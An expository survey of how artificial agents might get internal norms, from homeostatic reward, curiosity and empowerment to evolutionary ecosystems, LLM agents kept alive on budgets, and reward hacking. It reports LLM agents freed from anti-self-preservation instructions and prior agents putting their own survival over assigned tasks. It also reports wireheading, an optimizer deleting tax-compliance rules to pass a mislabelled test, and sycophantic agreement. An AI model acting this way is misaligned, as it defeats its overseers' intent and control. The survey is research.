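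Some researchers who use homeostatic rewards resist this conclusion. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (2024) treats homeostasis as an open-ended objective but classes it as an extrinsic motivation. This may be a difference in terminology, since Oudeyer and Kaplan also exclude the search for food from intrinsic motivation. A more serious objection comes from the history of the concept. In *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, Bechtel and Bich (2024) say that physiologists originally understood regulation broadly and that the cyberneticists narrowed it to negative feedback. Negative feedback can hold any quantity at any value, whether or not that value is good for anything. Bechtel and Bich instead connect homeostasis with how an organism maintains its organisation over time.

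The set point in Keramati and Gutkin's one-dimensional simulation can't be mistaken, because nothing else about the agent determines what it should be. If they changed it from 0 to 20, the agent would settle around 20 and be no worse off. By contrast, if a person's brain began to defend a lethal temperature, the new set point would be a mistake.

Some biologists think that bodies have no stored set points, only settling points, where opposing processes happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin answer that one can always describe such a system by an energy function that it tends to reduce, and treat this function as the drive. The set point would then come from the system's own dynamics instead of from an engineer. But the protocell shows why this isn't enough. At a constant food level of 1.4, its energy function has two low points, one where the cell is thriving and one where it is dead. A cell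 that starts with too little material would keep reducing its drive until it died.

The case for an engineer's set point is therefore strongest when the engineer could get it wrong. In EVAAA, a set point outside the viable range would kill the agent, but the program also defines that range. By contrast, if a physical robot's battery is permanently damaged below 10% charge, a set point of 5% is a mistake whatever the engineer intended, and replacing the reward function won't repair the battery. The set point is then an estimate of what the robot's hardware requires. A sceptic can still say that the damage matters only to the robot's owner, but the same challenge applies to the bacterium, as Corti's criticism of the organisational account showed.

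## Curiosity, control and predictability as internal standards

A designer who rewards an agent for meeting its bodily needs has to know what those needs are. Some researchers want a standard that doesn't depend on this knowledge. They compute it from a general feature of the agent's experience, so that the same formula could guide a robot in a kitchen or a character in a computer game. This would be especially useful in open-ended environments. Of the three main candidates, curiosity rewards learning about the world, empowerment rewards having control over it, and active inference favours experiences that match the agent's expectations.

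### Surprise and improvement

A curious agent has a model that predicts its next observation from its current observation and its action. In the simplest version, the reward is the size of the model's error. Unfamiliar places are hard to predict, so the agent visits them. As its model improves, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails if the agent finds something unpredictable. The standard example is a television showing random static. Each frame is as surprising as the last, so the agent can collect reward forever by watching. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) explains the problem by separating two sources of prediction error: uncertainty that more data would reduce, and randomness in the world itself.

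One remedy is to reward the fall in error. Suppose a room contains a coin that keeps flipping and a light that follows a rule. The model starts by guessing 0.5 for each, where 1 means heads or on, so its squared error is 0.25 for both. The coin's error stays at 0.25, but as the model learns the rule, the light's error falls to 0.09, then 0.01, then 0. An agent rewarded for error would end up watching the coin, while one rewarded for improvement would get 0.16, 0.08 and 0.01 from the light and nothing from the coin. These gains add up to the initial error of 0.25, so the total reward is limited, as it is with drive reduction.

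Hou and colleagues estimate improvement with a second network, which predicts how wrong the previous version of the model would have been. They tested this reward in a version of Mountain Car, a simple driving task, with an extra action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. Their agent covered 77% of the possible states without the extra action and 67% with it. An agent rewarded for disagreement among several models covered 91% without it and 61% with it. Rewarding improvement therefore seems to produce less exploration than rewarding disagreement when there is no noise.

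Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, suggests an easier fix for noise. The designer trains a network to infer the agent's action and measures surprise using only the features that this network relies on, which should leave out anything the agent can't control. In Hou and colleagues' test, however, a method of this kind fell from 91% to 13%. The agent's own action triggered the noise in that test, which may be why the filter didn't remove it.

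Noise can distract an agent without greatly reducing its success rate. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent rewarded for novelty with one trained to reach a particular goal. The novelty-seeking agent spent roughly two to four times as long as the other in the room with the noisy television, but the noise reduced their success rates by similar amounts, about 11% and 8%.

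Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, applies the idea of improvement to an agent that chooses its own goals. For each possible goal $g$, the agent has an estimate $\hat V_g$ of how well it will do, which may differ from the true value $V_g$. Gershman proposes that it choose goals by the total of the prediction errors it can expect, which comes to

$$U_g(s)=V_g(s)-\hat V_g(s)$$

A maze the agent has mastered scores zero, because the agent does exactly as well as it expects. An impossible goal also scores zero if the agent knows it's impossible. A goal with a true value of 0.6 that the agent estimates at 0.2 scores the difference, 0.4. The agent is therefore drawn to things it can do better than it thinks. Gershman compares this with experiments on four- and five-year-olds. When an adult asked the children to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach, but when asked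 to play a game, they tended to jump for a higher one. The proposal is not yet a practical algorithm.

### Control over what happens next

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of action can affect what happens next. For a state $s$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A;S'\mid S=s)$$

Here $A$ is the action and $S'$ is the next state. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information the next state provides about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action.

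Belikov gives the example of an agent in the middle of a small grid, which can move up, down, left or right. Each action leads to a different cell, and if the agent chooses them equally often, the four outcomes are equally likely:

$$4\times\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4 = 2\ \text{bits}$$

If bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it is, a corner has only three distinguishable outcomes, so empowerment there is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. On a floor so slippery that every action leads to a random neighbouring cell, empowerment is zero, because the outcome gives no information about which action the agent took. The agent is therefore not drawn to a television it can't control.

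Looking only one step ahead can miss control that depends on several actions together. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons twice, and a light comes on only if the two presses differ. If the first press is random and the agent forgets it, neither press alone helps predict the light. The two presses together determine it, so empowerment over two steps is 1 bit. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes multi-step empowerment as the amount of information an agent can send to its future self. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) interprets empowerment as preparedness, since an agent with many options is ready for goals it doesn't have yet.

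Empowerment is hard to calculate in large worlds, and for years researchers tested it mainly in small ones. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate it by training an agent in many skills and measuring how well a classifier can distinguish them by their results. A second policy then learns to reach the states from which the agent can carry out the most distinguishable skills.

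They tried this in the survival world Crafter. After a billion steps of training, their agents typically unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements in a run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agents driven by intrinsic reward. The agents gathered materials, made tools, fought off zombies and, early in training, built houses out of plants and crafting tables. A dead agent has no control over anything, so staying alive helped them earn reward even though survival wasn't rewarded separately. Agents rewarded only for surviving learned to protect themselves but didn't learn the more complex crafting.

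Ji and colleagues still had to decide what the agent should have control over. In Crafter they counted only its inventory, and left out health, hunger and thirst, because precise control over its health would include the ability to lower it. In another environment, a simulated ant shared an arena with a ball. When they measured empowerment over everything, including the ant's joints and position, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, but it went to the ball when they measured empowerment over the ball's position alone.

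### Staying with the best toy

The ant that stops in the middle of the arena is doing what the formula rewards, because it has the most options there. Lyons and Herrmann, in *Reflexive Reinforcement Learning*, note that empowerment was meant to identify good states in an environment the agent already knows, not to make it explore. Stopping is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to keep exploring.

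Belikov calls a more extreme version "camping on a toy". A dial with 16 settings, any of which the agent can select in one step, offers 4 bits at every step, twice as much as the best cell in the grid. An agent maximising one-step empowerment would therefore do better to stay and turn the dial. Two agents could get the same effect by exchanging meaningless messages, if each replied predictably.

Rewarding information about the world doesn't necessarily avoid such traps. Each throw of a fair die gives an observer about 2.6 bits of information about how it landed, so an agent rewarded for this information could throw dice for ever. Rewarding learning progress avoids this trap, because the agent's model of a fair die soon stops improving. But Belikov warns that an agent can also exhaust a fixed intrinsic objective, and then has no reason to produce anything new.

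Belikov doubts that a better formula will solve the problem, and suggests changing the world instead. People who love computer games eventually stop to eat, so he proposes giving agents a limited store of energy that every action reduces and food restores. As energy runs low, their movements become weaker or less predictable. If a hungry agent in the middle of the grid moves in a random direction half the time, its empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45. It then has a reason to find food even though it receives no reward for eating.

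Belikov has proposed an experiment but has no results yet. It would place predators and prey in a world with a controllable toy, a noisy television or a message channel, and record how long the predators spend on toys and how hungry they get before hunting. Switching off the effect of energy on movement would show whether the predators were regulating their energy or following prey for some other reason.

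The proposal should work better with empowerment than with raw curiosity. Hunger makes the agent's movements less predictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction error might earn reward by starving. Even with empowerment, the agent could eat and then return to its toy. Scarce food would prevent it from staying with the toy all the time, but it would need another reason to try anything new between meals, such as prey that learned to avoid the agent.

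### Expecting to stay alive

Active inference starts from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. According to this principle, organisms act to remain in the states they expect to be in, given the kind of organism they are. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\log p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability that the agent's model gives it. Surprise is often impractical to calculate because this requires considering every possible cause of the observation. The agent therefore minimises free energy instead, which is never less than surprise and is easier to calculate.

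One objection is that an agent could best minimize surprise by sitting in a dark, silent room. This dark-room problem is roughly the reverse of the noisy-television problem, because the agent gets stuck where nothing happens.

The usual answer is that the probabilities include prior preferences, which describe the observations the agent should have, whatever its recent experience. Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. Its surprise is then about 0.15 bits each time it finds itself fed and about 3.3 bits each time it finds itself hungry. A dark room without food is therefore very surprising to it, even if it can predict perfectly that nothing will change.

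An agent that plans ahead compares actions by their expected free energy, which is roughly

$$G = \mathbb{E}[-\log p^{*}(o)]-\mathbb{E}[\text{information gained}]$$

where $p^{*}$ contains the preferences. The second term gives the agent another reason to leave the dark room, since it will learn nothing there. *Active Inference* (2026) reports that as such an agent explored, its empowerment rose even though empowerment wasn't part of its objective. The measure was subjective empowerment, which is the control that the agent believes it has, so this alone doesn't show that the agent could do more.

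However, the preferences can keep the agent out of the dark room only if experience doesn't overwrite them. If the animal learned all its expectations from experience, a long stay would teach it to expect hunger, and its surprise would fall towards zero as it starved. The preferences therefore function much like set points in homeostatic reinforcement learning, and somebody usually has to supply them in an artificial agent.

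### Does a general formula give the agent its own standard?

Hamidi and Deacon think that adding curiosity or empowerment does nothing to give an agent norms of its own. In line with their regress argument, they say such methods "merely replace one human-designed objective with another".

Rafiee and Sutton are more favourable. They regard learning progress and active inference as steps, though only partial ones, towards evaluation centred on the agent, because the standards of success are less rigidly fixed in advance. They also include methods that let an agent treat outcomes it has already achieved as new goals.

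The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress. With a task reward, two agents that reach the same square get the same score. Under Gershman's formula, the same goal can be worth pursuing for one agent but not for another, depending on what each has learned. Gershman calls a standard endogenous if its definition depends on features of the agent in this way. Hamidi and Deacon could accept all of this, since a person still chose the formula.

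Whether a norm is internally grounded depends more on whether its formula tracks what the agent needs. An agent that destroyed itself in a very informative way might score well on curiosity. Empowerment is closer to a norm based on survival, because death removes all control, but Ji and colleagues left health out of it because control over health isn't the same as being healthy. Belikov's energy limits would strengthen empowerment's connection to survival by making the agent's control depend on its condition, though a designer would still write the rule connecting the two.

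### Can the free energy principle represent a history?

*The Problem of Meaning* defends active inference more ambitiously, arguing that the free energy principle could provide the mathematics for agents that develop their own norms through self-sustaining patterns of behaviour. The paper concedes that the principle applies too widely to identify such agents by itself. Two swinging pendulums that synchronise can be modelled as if each were inferring the other's state, but neither can choose to change its relation to the other. The paper reserves the term "adaptive active inference" for systems that select actions by their expected free energy. Its example is a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food in this way.

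Critics, including Di Paolo, object that the principle can't represent an organism's history. It describes a system that keeps returning to a characteristic set of states, and they say that once the system has returned, its history no longer makes a difference. But an animal can go through metamorphosis or learn a skill that reorganises its behaviour, and afterwards different things may count as success for it.

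*The Problem of Meaning* replies that some systems are metastable, meaning that they approach one pattern of activity after another without settling into any. Such systems can revisit the same states on average while their path still matters. Whether this answers the critics depends on what they mean by history. If they mean only that the past affects the present, a model can include memory in its state. If they mean that an organism can develop kinds of state that nobody could have listed beforehand, metastability doesn't obviously help, because the model still needs a fixed set of states to move among. The paper acknowledges that, as far as its authors know, nobody has yet built the formal models its reply calls for.

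Another objection, from Aguilera and colleagues, is that the mathematics behind the principle holds only for systems that influence their surroundings in the same way as their surroundings influence them. *The Problem of Meaning* answers that the principle is general enough to represent many kinds of system approximately, including, perhaps, agents with their own norms. But an approximation that left out the asymmetry between an agent and its surroundings would omit one of the three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set for agency, that an agent be a source of its interaction with the world.

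## Survival in place of a written objective

A formula for curiosity or empowerment is more general than a reward for collecting cans, but someone still has to write it before the agent starts. Some researchers in artificial life think a prewritten objective can't work in an open-ended environment. An objective can rank only outcomes that its author can describe, and an open-ended environment keeps producing outcomes that nobody has described. They propose leaving the objective out. Agents that survive may reproduce, while the others disappear.

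A reward of −1 for dying expresses the goal of survival in any environment, so the claim that nobody can write an objective is too strong if taken literally. A single agent can hardly learn from this reward, because the only informative reward arrives when the agent can no longer use it. A population can use it, because the agents that die leave room for the descendants of those that survive. Evolution doesn't need advice on how to survive, which designers can't write in advance.

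### Inheriting a sense of what is good

Ackley and Littman combined this kind of selection with learning in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the model, in which simulated agents moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. An agent died if its energy ran too low or a predator caught it. It could reproduce once it had stored enough energy, without being scored by a formula. It did so either by copying its own genes with mutations or by mixing them with a neighbour's.

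Each agent had two neural networks. The evaluation network gave the agent's situation a numerical score for how good it was, based on inputs including what the agent could see and how much energy it had. The agent inherited this network and kept it unchanged for life. The action network chose where to move. It also began with inherited settings, but the agent adjusted them by reinforcement learning, using the change in its evaluation from one step to the next as the reward. An agent that inherited a tendency to score being near food highly would therefore learn to approach food.

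The reward resembles the relief of a drive in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, except that the drive comes from the population's history. Singh and colleagues also searched for good rewards, but compared the candidates using a fitness function they had written themselves. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that learning can't improve an animal's chances unless the animal has some innate way, such as pain, of evaluating what it does, and that this has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates.

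Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long populations lasted before going extinct. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest. Those that only learned came a close second, and those that only evolved were far behind. This is good evidence that learning helped populations survive, but weaker evidence that evolving the evaluations did, since populations that couldn't improve their evaluations over the generations lasted nearly as long.

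In the early generations of populations that both learned and evolved, the genes for valuing food stayed much the same across the population, while those for initial behaviour varied. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which learning a useful behaviour keeps animals alive long enough for evolution to make the behaviour innate.

A simpler model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan shows why learning can help evolution in this way. A network has 20 connections, and only one of about a million possible settings works. The genes fix some connections and leave the rest open, and the network gets 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. A network with ten connections fixed correctly and ten left open has about a 62% chance of finding the answer. Without the guesses, it would do no better than a network with every connection wrong, so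 selection would not favour it. Evolution found networks with all 20 connections fixed correctly only in the simulations that allowed guessing.

Once approaching food is innate, an agent no longer has to value food to eat. Selection then does less to keep the evaluation accurate, and an agent could live well even if its evaluation network gave food a low score. An evolved standard therefore tracks what an agent needs only as long as the agent depends on that standard for learning.

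### A pass mark instead of a score

Ackley and Littman's agents could reproduce more if they gathered more energy, so selection still favoured those that gathered the most. In 2010, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described a method that removes this advantage too. It uses a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail test that gives candidates no extra credit for passing easily. Hamidi and Deacon connect the idea with the economist Herbert Simon's observation that organisms generally do well enough to get by and don't find the best possible option.

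Suppose a robot needs five units of energy to reproduce. If offspring are proportional to energy, a robot that collects 50 units has ten times as many as one that collects five, and its behavior soon dominates the population. Under a minimal criterion, both have the same number of offspring. A robot that gets its five units in an unusual way, perhaps by climbing, can stay in the population, and its descendants may later reach food that the others can't.

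A pass mark gives little direction by itself. It doesn't distinguish a robot that collected four units from one that collected none, and it doesn't rank the robots that pass. Hamidi and Deacon therefore describe it alongside two other sources of variety. In niching, organisms avoid competition by using resources that others leave alone. In coevolution, organisms change their environment, which changes what it takes to live there.

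Some programs let the environment evolve as well. Suppose a population of robots evolves alongside a population of mazes. A robot reproduces if it can solve at least one maze, and the program copies a maze, with small changes, if at least one robot can solve it. A maze that no robot can solve leaves no copies, but the mazes can become harder as the robots improve, without anyone having to plan their order.

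Hamidi and Deacon would keep optimisation because they think it works well for problems that someone can already state. They think the search for variety also has a role, since it produces new kinds of solution and even new objectives. Quality-diversity algorithms combine the two by collecting many different kinds of solution and improving each kind separately.

The method reduces how much the designer has to specify about success, but the designer still decides what counts as viable. If that standard is very low, almost every robot passes and there is little selection. If only robots that solve one particular maze can reproduce, the designer has specified a task.

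### Sixty thousand agents and no reward

In a simulated ecosystem, surviving long enough to reproduce takes the place of a separate test. A group led by Aaron Walsman at Harvard's Kempner Institute has studied such ecosystems on a large scale. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) starts from a standard model of several agents learning together, removes the reward function, and adds a record of which agents are alive and who their parents were.

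The worlds are square grids, the largest with just over a million cells and more than 60,000 agents. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material they are made of. Every action uses water and energy. A parent gives some of its biomass to its child, and an agent that dies leaves its biomass on the ground, where others can eat it. Agents that run short of a critical resource quickly lose health, and the rest eventually die of old age.

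A small neural network without memory controls each agent. A child gets a copy of its parent's network with small random changes, and the network then stays the same for life. Walsman explains in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that mutation is the only way these agents change. Unlike Ackley and Littman's agents, they have no evaluation network, so nothing inside them rates a situation as good or bad.

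One set of experiments simulated a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. One kind of agent could sense only its own condition and the cell it stood on. In a typical run with these agents on a 256 × 256 grid, they multiplied in the water, but some wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back and died. Their deaths gradually moved the biomass onto land, where the survivors couldn't use it. The last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

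When the agents also had a compass, the run began in much the same way. After about 150,000 steps, however, some agents were walking inland to eat the remains and then returning to the water. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population lasted for the full two million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining, and count it as having emerged when the loose biomass on land falls at least 10% from its peak. They ran four trials under each condition:

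| Grid | With compass: mining emerged | With compass: went extinct | No compass: mining emerged | No compass: went extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Four trials is a small sample, so the group ran 192 more on two of the grid sizes. Populations on the 128 × 128 grid went extinct at about 25 times the rate of those on the 512 × 512 grid, and mining emerged at about a sixth of the rate. A compass made a similar difference to extinction and a larger one to mining.

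Bejjani and colleagues tested whether large worlds do better simply because they contain more agents, and so more chances for a lucky mutation. They compared four large worlds with 16 medium and 64 small ones, giving each group the same total area and total number of starting agents. Mining emerged in all four large worlds and 15 of the medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small worlds, many of which lost their whole population. Separate small worlds are therefore no substitute for a large one. One reason may be that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, which leaves more time for other ways of living to develop.

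The shape of the land also affected whether agents learned to mine. On an island, walking straight east or west always leads back to water, and agents with a compass learned to mine in all four trials. Around a lake, where no such simple rule works, they learned to mine in only two of four trials, and the other two populations died out.

In other experiments, set in open water, some agents could see the surrounding 7 × 7 patch of cells. Agents with or without sight could attack, killing every agent in the 3 × 3 square in front of them. On the 512 × 512 grid, the sighted populations averaged about 16,300 agents, compared with 7,300 for blind agents, which had only a compass. The sighted agents moved less and ate more. They attacked on 1.5% of their turns and killed about 0.75 agents per attack, while the blind agents attacked on 4.5% of theirs and killed about 0.38.

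This suggests that skilled hunting evolved, but kills per attack are an imperfect measure of skill. On the 128 × 128 grid, the blind agents averaged slightly more kills per attack than the sighted ones. Bejjani and colleagues found that blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where one attack can kill several neighbours without aiming. The evidence that sighted agents foraged better is clearer, because their populations also held more of the world's biomass in their bodies.

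### Language models that pay their way

The Kempner agents begin with random networks and need many generations of deaths to produce anything useful. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) began with language models that could already write, program and use the internet. It ran six agents for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026, and organised each around its own persistence instead of an assigned task. Two agents used Claude models, two used Gemini, one used GPT and one used a smaller model running locally.

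Each agent had a budget, and every call to its language model cost money. If the budget ran out, the agent counted as dead. A timer woke each agent regularly. Because a language model retains nothing between sessions, the agent then read files describing who it was, what it remembered and how it had decided to act. It could rewrite these files to influence what it did the next time it woke.

Masumori and colleagues used a language model instead of a reward function. The model read what an agent had done and what had happened as a result, and appraised it in words. Another process revised the agent's written policy when the same lesson recurred. They argue that reducing the appraisal to a single number would bring back the fixed objective they wanted to avoid.

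Verbal appraisal can take account of things nobody thought to measure, but it still relies on a given standard. The appraising model learned from human writing and from its developers' training, so its appraisals reflect the standards of those writers and developers. The agent must also still choose one action over another, which implies some ranking, even if the ranking changes from day to day. Masumori and colleagues have not yet tested how well the method works.

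The agents' first problem was a timer that woke them every five minutes, which led one agent to spend most of its daily budget waking up only to go back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, this agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description around a greeting to the next self to wake. Later the agents could set the interval themselves.

The agents found it hard to earn a living online because websites blocked them with phone checks and tests meant to keep out bots, and mass posting attracted little attention. One agent, liv, ran a command using a key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. The agents responded by recording how far they trusted each contact. They also developed a system for vouching for one another and a protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent whose host machine had failed.

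They also did many things that had no obvious connection with survival. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another turned models of artificial life into animations made of text characters. On about the 79th day, sami published a book of its essays, and six days later a stranger bought it for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

By then the agents had run out of money. Each had started with $600 and none had earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers provided $15 a day. At that rate, the proceeds of the book would have paid for eight hours. Masumori and colleagues attribute the failure both to the agents and to a world that gives software few ways to earn money. They observe that a language model that is good at solving problems it is given is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to survive.

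### Did the threat of death make the agents more active?

At first the OpenLife agents did little except respond to messages. Their software came with instructions telling each one that it was a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were artificial life, living in the real world. They also relabelled "Assistant" and "User" as "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts that the agents read.

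Self-initiated activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate emergence from the effect of the new instructions. The agents had faced the same budget before the change without becoming very active, which suggests the instructions mattered more than the threat of running out. When the allowance removed much of that threat, the agents sent fewer messages overall, but the share they initiated stayed high. The researchers changed other parts of the system during the same weeks, so neither comparison is conclusive.

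The measure is also loose. It counts a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a reply sent after 20 minutes would qualify. The agents sometimes came across descriptions of the project as an experiment in artificial life, which may have influenced how they wrote about themselves.

Masumori and colleagues found that the content of what the agents wrote unprompted became more distinctive between early April and mid-May, though the agents continued to sound alike in conversation. Differences between their language models may explain some of the distinctiveness, but they don't easily explain the increase because they were there from the start. A more likely reason is that each agent kept reading and adding to its own memories.

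OpenLife did not test whether persistence can select good behaviour, because the agents didn't reproduce and the researchers paid to keep them running when they couldn't support themselves. The budget could influence an agent only through what the agent read about its finances and what it could afford to do. Masumori and a colleague had earlier reported that language-model agents facing scarcity in a simulation sometimes put their own survival ahead of an assigned task, but that behaviour also came from a model that people had already trained.

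### An agent with nothing to do

A study of undirected play is a useful comparison because its agents had neither a task nor any need to survive. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put a coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Thirteen copies, all running Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours there separately. Every hour, the island reset and the agent lost its recent context but kept its written notes.

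The agents climbed the hills, stacked cubes into towers and spelled out words. They bowled the rock at rows of cubes and used the ring as a basketball hoop. One challenged itself to hop around a circle of eight cubes without touching the ground. Another announced a record of 50 juggling catches, but later noticed that the cubes had hardly left its hands, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

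Some of this activity was useful later. Cloos and colleagues gave the experienced agents four tasks and compared them with newcomers that had no notes. In an hour, the experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. The experienced agents were no better at building a single tall tower. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes. When the researchers deleted this from its notes, it built two five-cube towers instead of six.

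The agents were under some pressure to act. Whenever one stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted, and a file described it as curious and easily bored. But five more agents without this description, and with a shorter system prompt, took up about as wide a range of activities. Changing the language model made a much bigger difference. Only one of five agents using GPT-5.5 reported building a tower, and none of the five using Kimi K2.6 reported making patterns on the ground. So the variety depended heavily on what the model had learned in training.

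This weakens the case that survival pressure led to OpenLife's music and essays, since a capable model can produce varied, self-chosen activity with nothing at stake. The Kempner results are better evidence for survival pressure, because those agents started with random networks and had no other source of direction.

The island also shows what a survival test could add. One agent tried jumping early on, wrongly concluded that it was useless for climbing, and recorded this in its notes as verified. It never reached a raised platform in 30 hours, and spent most of its time arranging cubes into shapes such as a butterfly and a sailboat. It needed nothing on the platforms, but if all the food had been there, it would have had to correct its mistake or starve.

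### What the designer still chooses

In each of these projects, people decided what could kill an agent and what happened after it died. An island agent that walked off the edge reappeared at its starting point, and one agent used this to get inside the ring. An OpenLife agent that ran out of money kept its files, so a new payment could start it again. Death is final for an individual in the Kempner worlds, but only because the program never brings it back.

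The designer's choices also affect what evolves. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from an attack, agents attacked much less often and populations grew. Starting with less biomass made mining less reliable and extinction more likely, and populations died out when the mutation rate was too high or too low.

A defender of the approach can reply that animals didn't choose their planet either. The laws of chemistry determine what a bacterium needs but don't prescribe how it swims, and the rules of the beach world determine that agents need water but don't prescribe trips inland. A designer may not know everything the rules allow. Six of the island agents discovered that an object travels much higher if they throw it mid-jump. Cloos and colleagues hadn't known this was possible, because a coding assistant had added the rule while writing the simulation.

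Replacing a written objective with survival is a good reply to the charge that the designer secretly wrote the behaviour, but it does less to show that the needs belong to the agent. A designer can delete the need for water in a simulated world as easily as a reward for drinking, which is not true of a physical robot's need for power. OpenLife is a mixed case, because its language models cost money to run, but the researchers decided whether an agent had to earn that money.

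Leaving out the objective also makes it harder to get a particular result. An engineer who wants agents to forage inland can't reward them for doing so. She can put food on land, give the agents a compass and wait. But on the smallest beaches, half of the populations never learned to forage inland, and three out of four died out.

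## Whether internal norms are harder to game

An agent may find a way to collect a reward without producing the result the engineer wanted. For example, a robot that gets +1 for each can it drops in a bin could tip the bin over and drop the same cans in again. Some researchers think this happens because the goal came from someone else, and they expect an agent with needs of its own to be less prone to it. Others expect the same problem wherever an agent can influence the signal it learns from, even if that signal is its own hunger.

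### Reward hacking, farming and wireheading

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition in 2022, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the reward the designer wrote, and $J_2(\pi)$ its total under a reward that captures what the designer wants. The written reward is hackable if the agent has two possible policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

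$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the score but makes the real outcome worse. One such pair is enough for the score to be gameable, even if neither policy is the best available.

Farming is a form of reward hacking in which the agent repeats a rewarded cycle of events in the world, as the robot does with its bin. In wireheading, the agent gets reward by changing the reward signal or the signal's inputs instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. The robot would be wireheading if it learned to trip its own can counter.

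In a case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program for improving an AI agent's instructions deleted the rules on tax compliance, because a mislabelled test case made the agent's correct warnings about missing tax clauses count as errors.

### Do borrowed goals cause reward hacking?

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that we should expect reward hacking from agents with no motivation of their own. If a cleaning robot's reward depends on its sensors registering no mess, it can earn the reward by turning off its camera. Kiefer thinks a pure reinforcement learner has no reason to do anything else, and that more capable learners should be more inclined to do it. In living things, by contrast, motivation comes from the physics of the body, including its random fluctuations, and not from a fixed code. Kiefer says this lets organisms revise their own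 drives and "precludes myopic reward hacking as a rule".

Addiction is a problem for this view. People have bodies and motives of their own, but some still pursue drugs at the expense of their health. Kiefer calls addiction pathological, which implies that people have some other standard by which it is a mistake. That standard might help them recover, but it doesn't always prevent addiction.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) also treats such failures as structural, but attributes them to optimisation. A system that combines everything into one score will trade away values that should be fixed limits. For example, language models trained on human ratings agree with a user's false statement when disagreeing would lower the expected score. If this is right, giving an agent its own needs won't help as long as it still maximises a single score, as an agent that learns from the relief of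 hunger does.

In *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, Zare (2026) proposes removing the score. In this theoretical design, small computing units compete for energy, vary at random, and disappear if they run out. Zare compares them to a river, which follows the terrain without "hacking" it, and says that gaming a human's intentions becomes "structurally impossible".

Internal norms are harder to game by definition if nobody wants anything from the units, since there is then no purpose to defeat. But Zare wants the units to become intelligent, and concedes that the rule for gaining and losing energy is a designed selection criterion. A unit that exploited an error in the energy accounting could thrive without becoming intelligent.

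Such errors are common. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of unexpected results, and one of its four categories covers cases where evolution exploited an unknown bug. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes, for machine learning, between gaming a flawed signal and breaking a constraint that the developers took for granted. Removing the written reward prevents only the first. The EVAAA agents that ended their own episodes when they couldn't find food show that a survival world can have loopholes too.

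### Do bounded needs remove the temptation?

A more modest argument is that an internal norm can limit how much an agent gains from a loophole. A robot that earns +1 per can could go on earning forever, so a loophole could yield any amount of reward. An agent driven by hunger gains nothing from another meal once it has eaten enough.

Pihlakas (2024) argues in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* that bounded objectives of this kind lower the stakes and so reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Kiefer agrees that a "paperclip stabilizer" may be less threatening than a machine that makes as many paperclips as possible, but thinks the deeper problem is the lack of real motivation.

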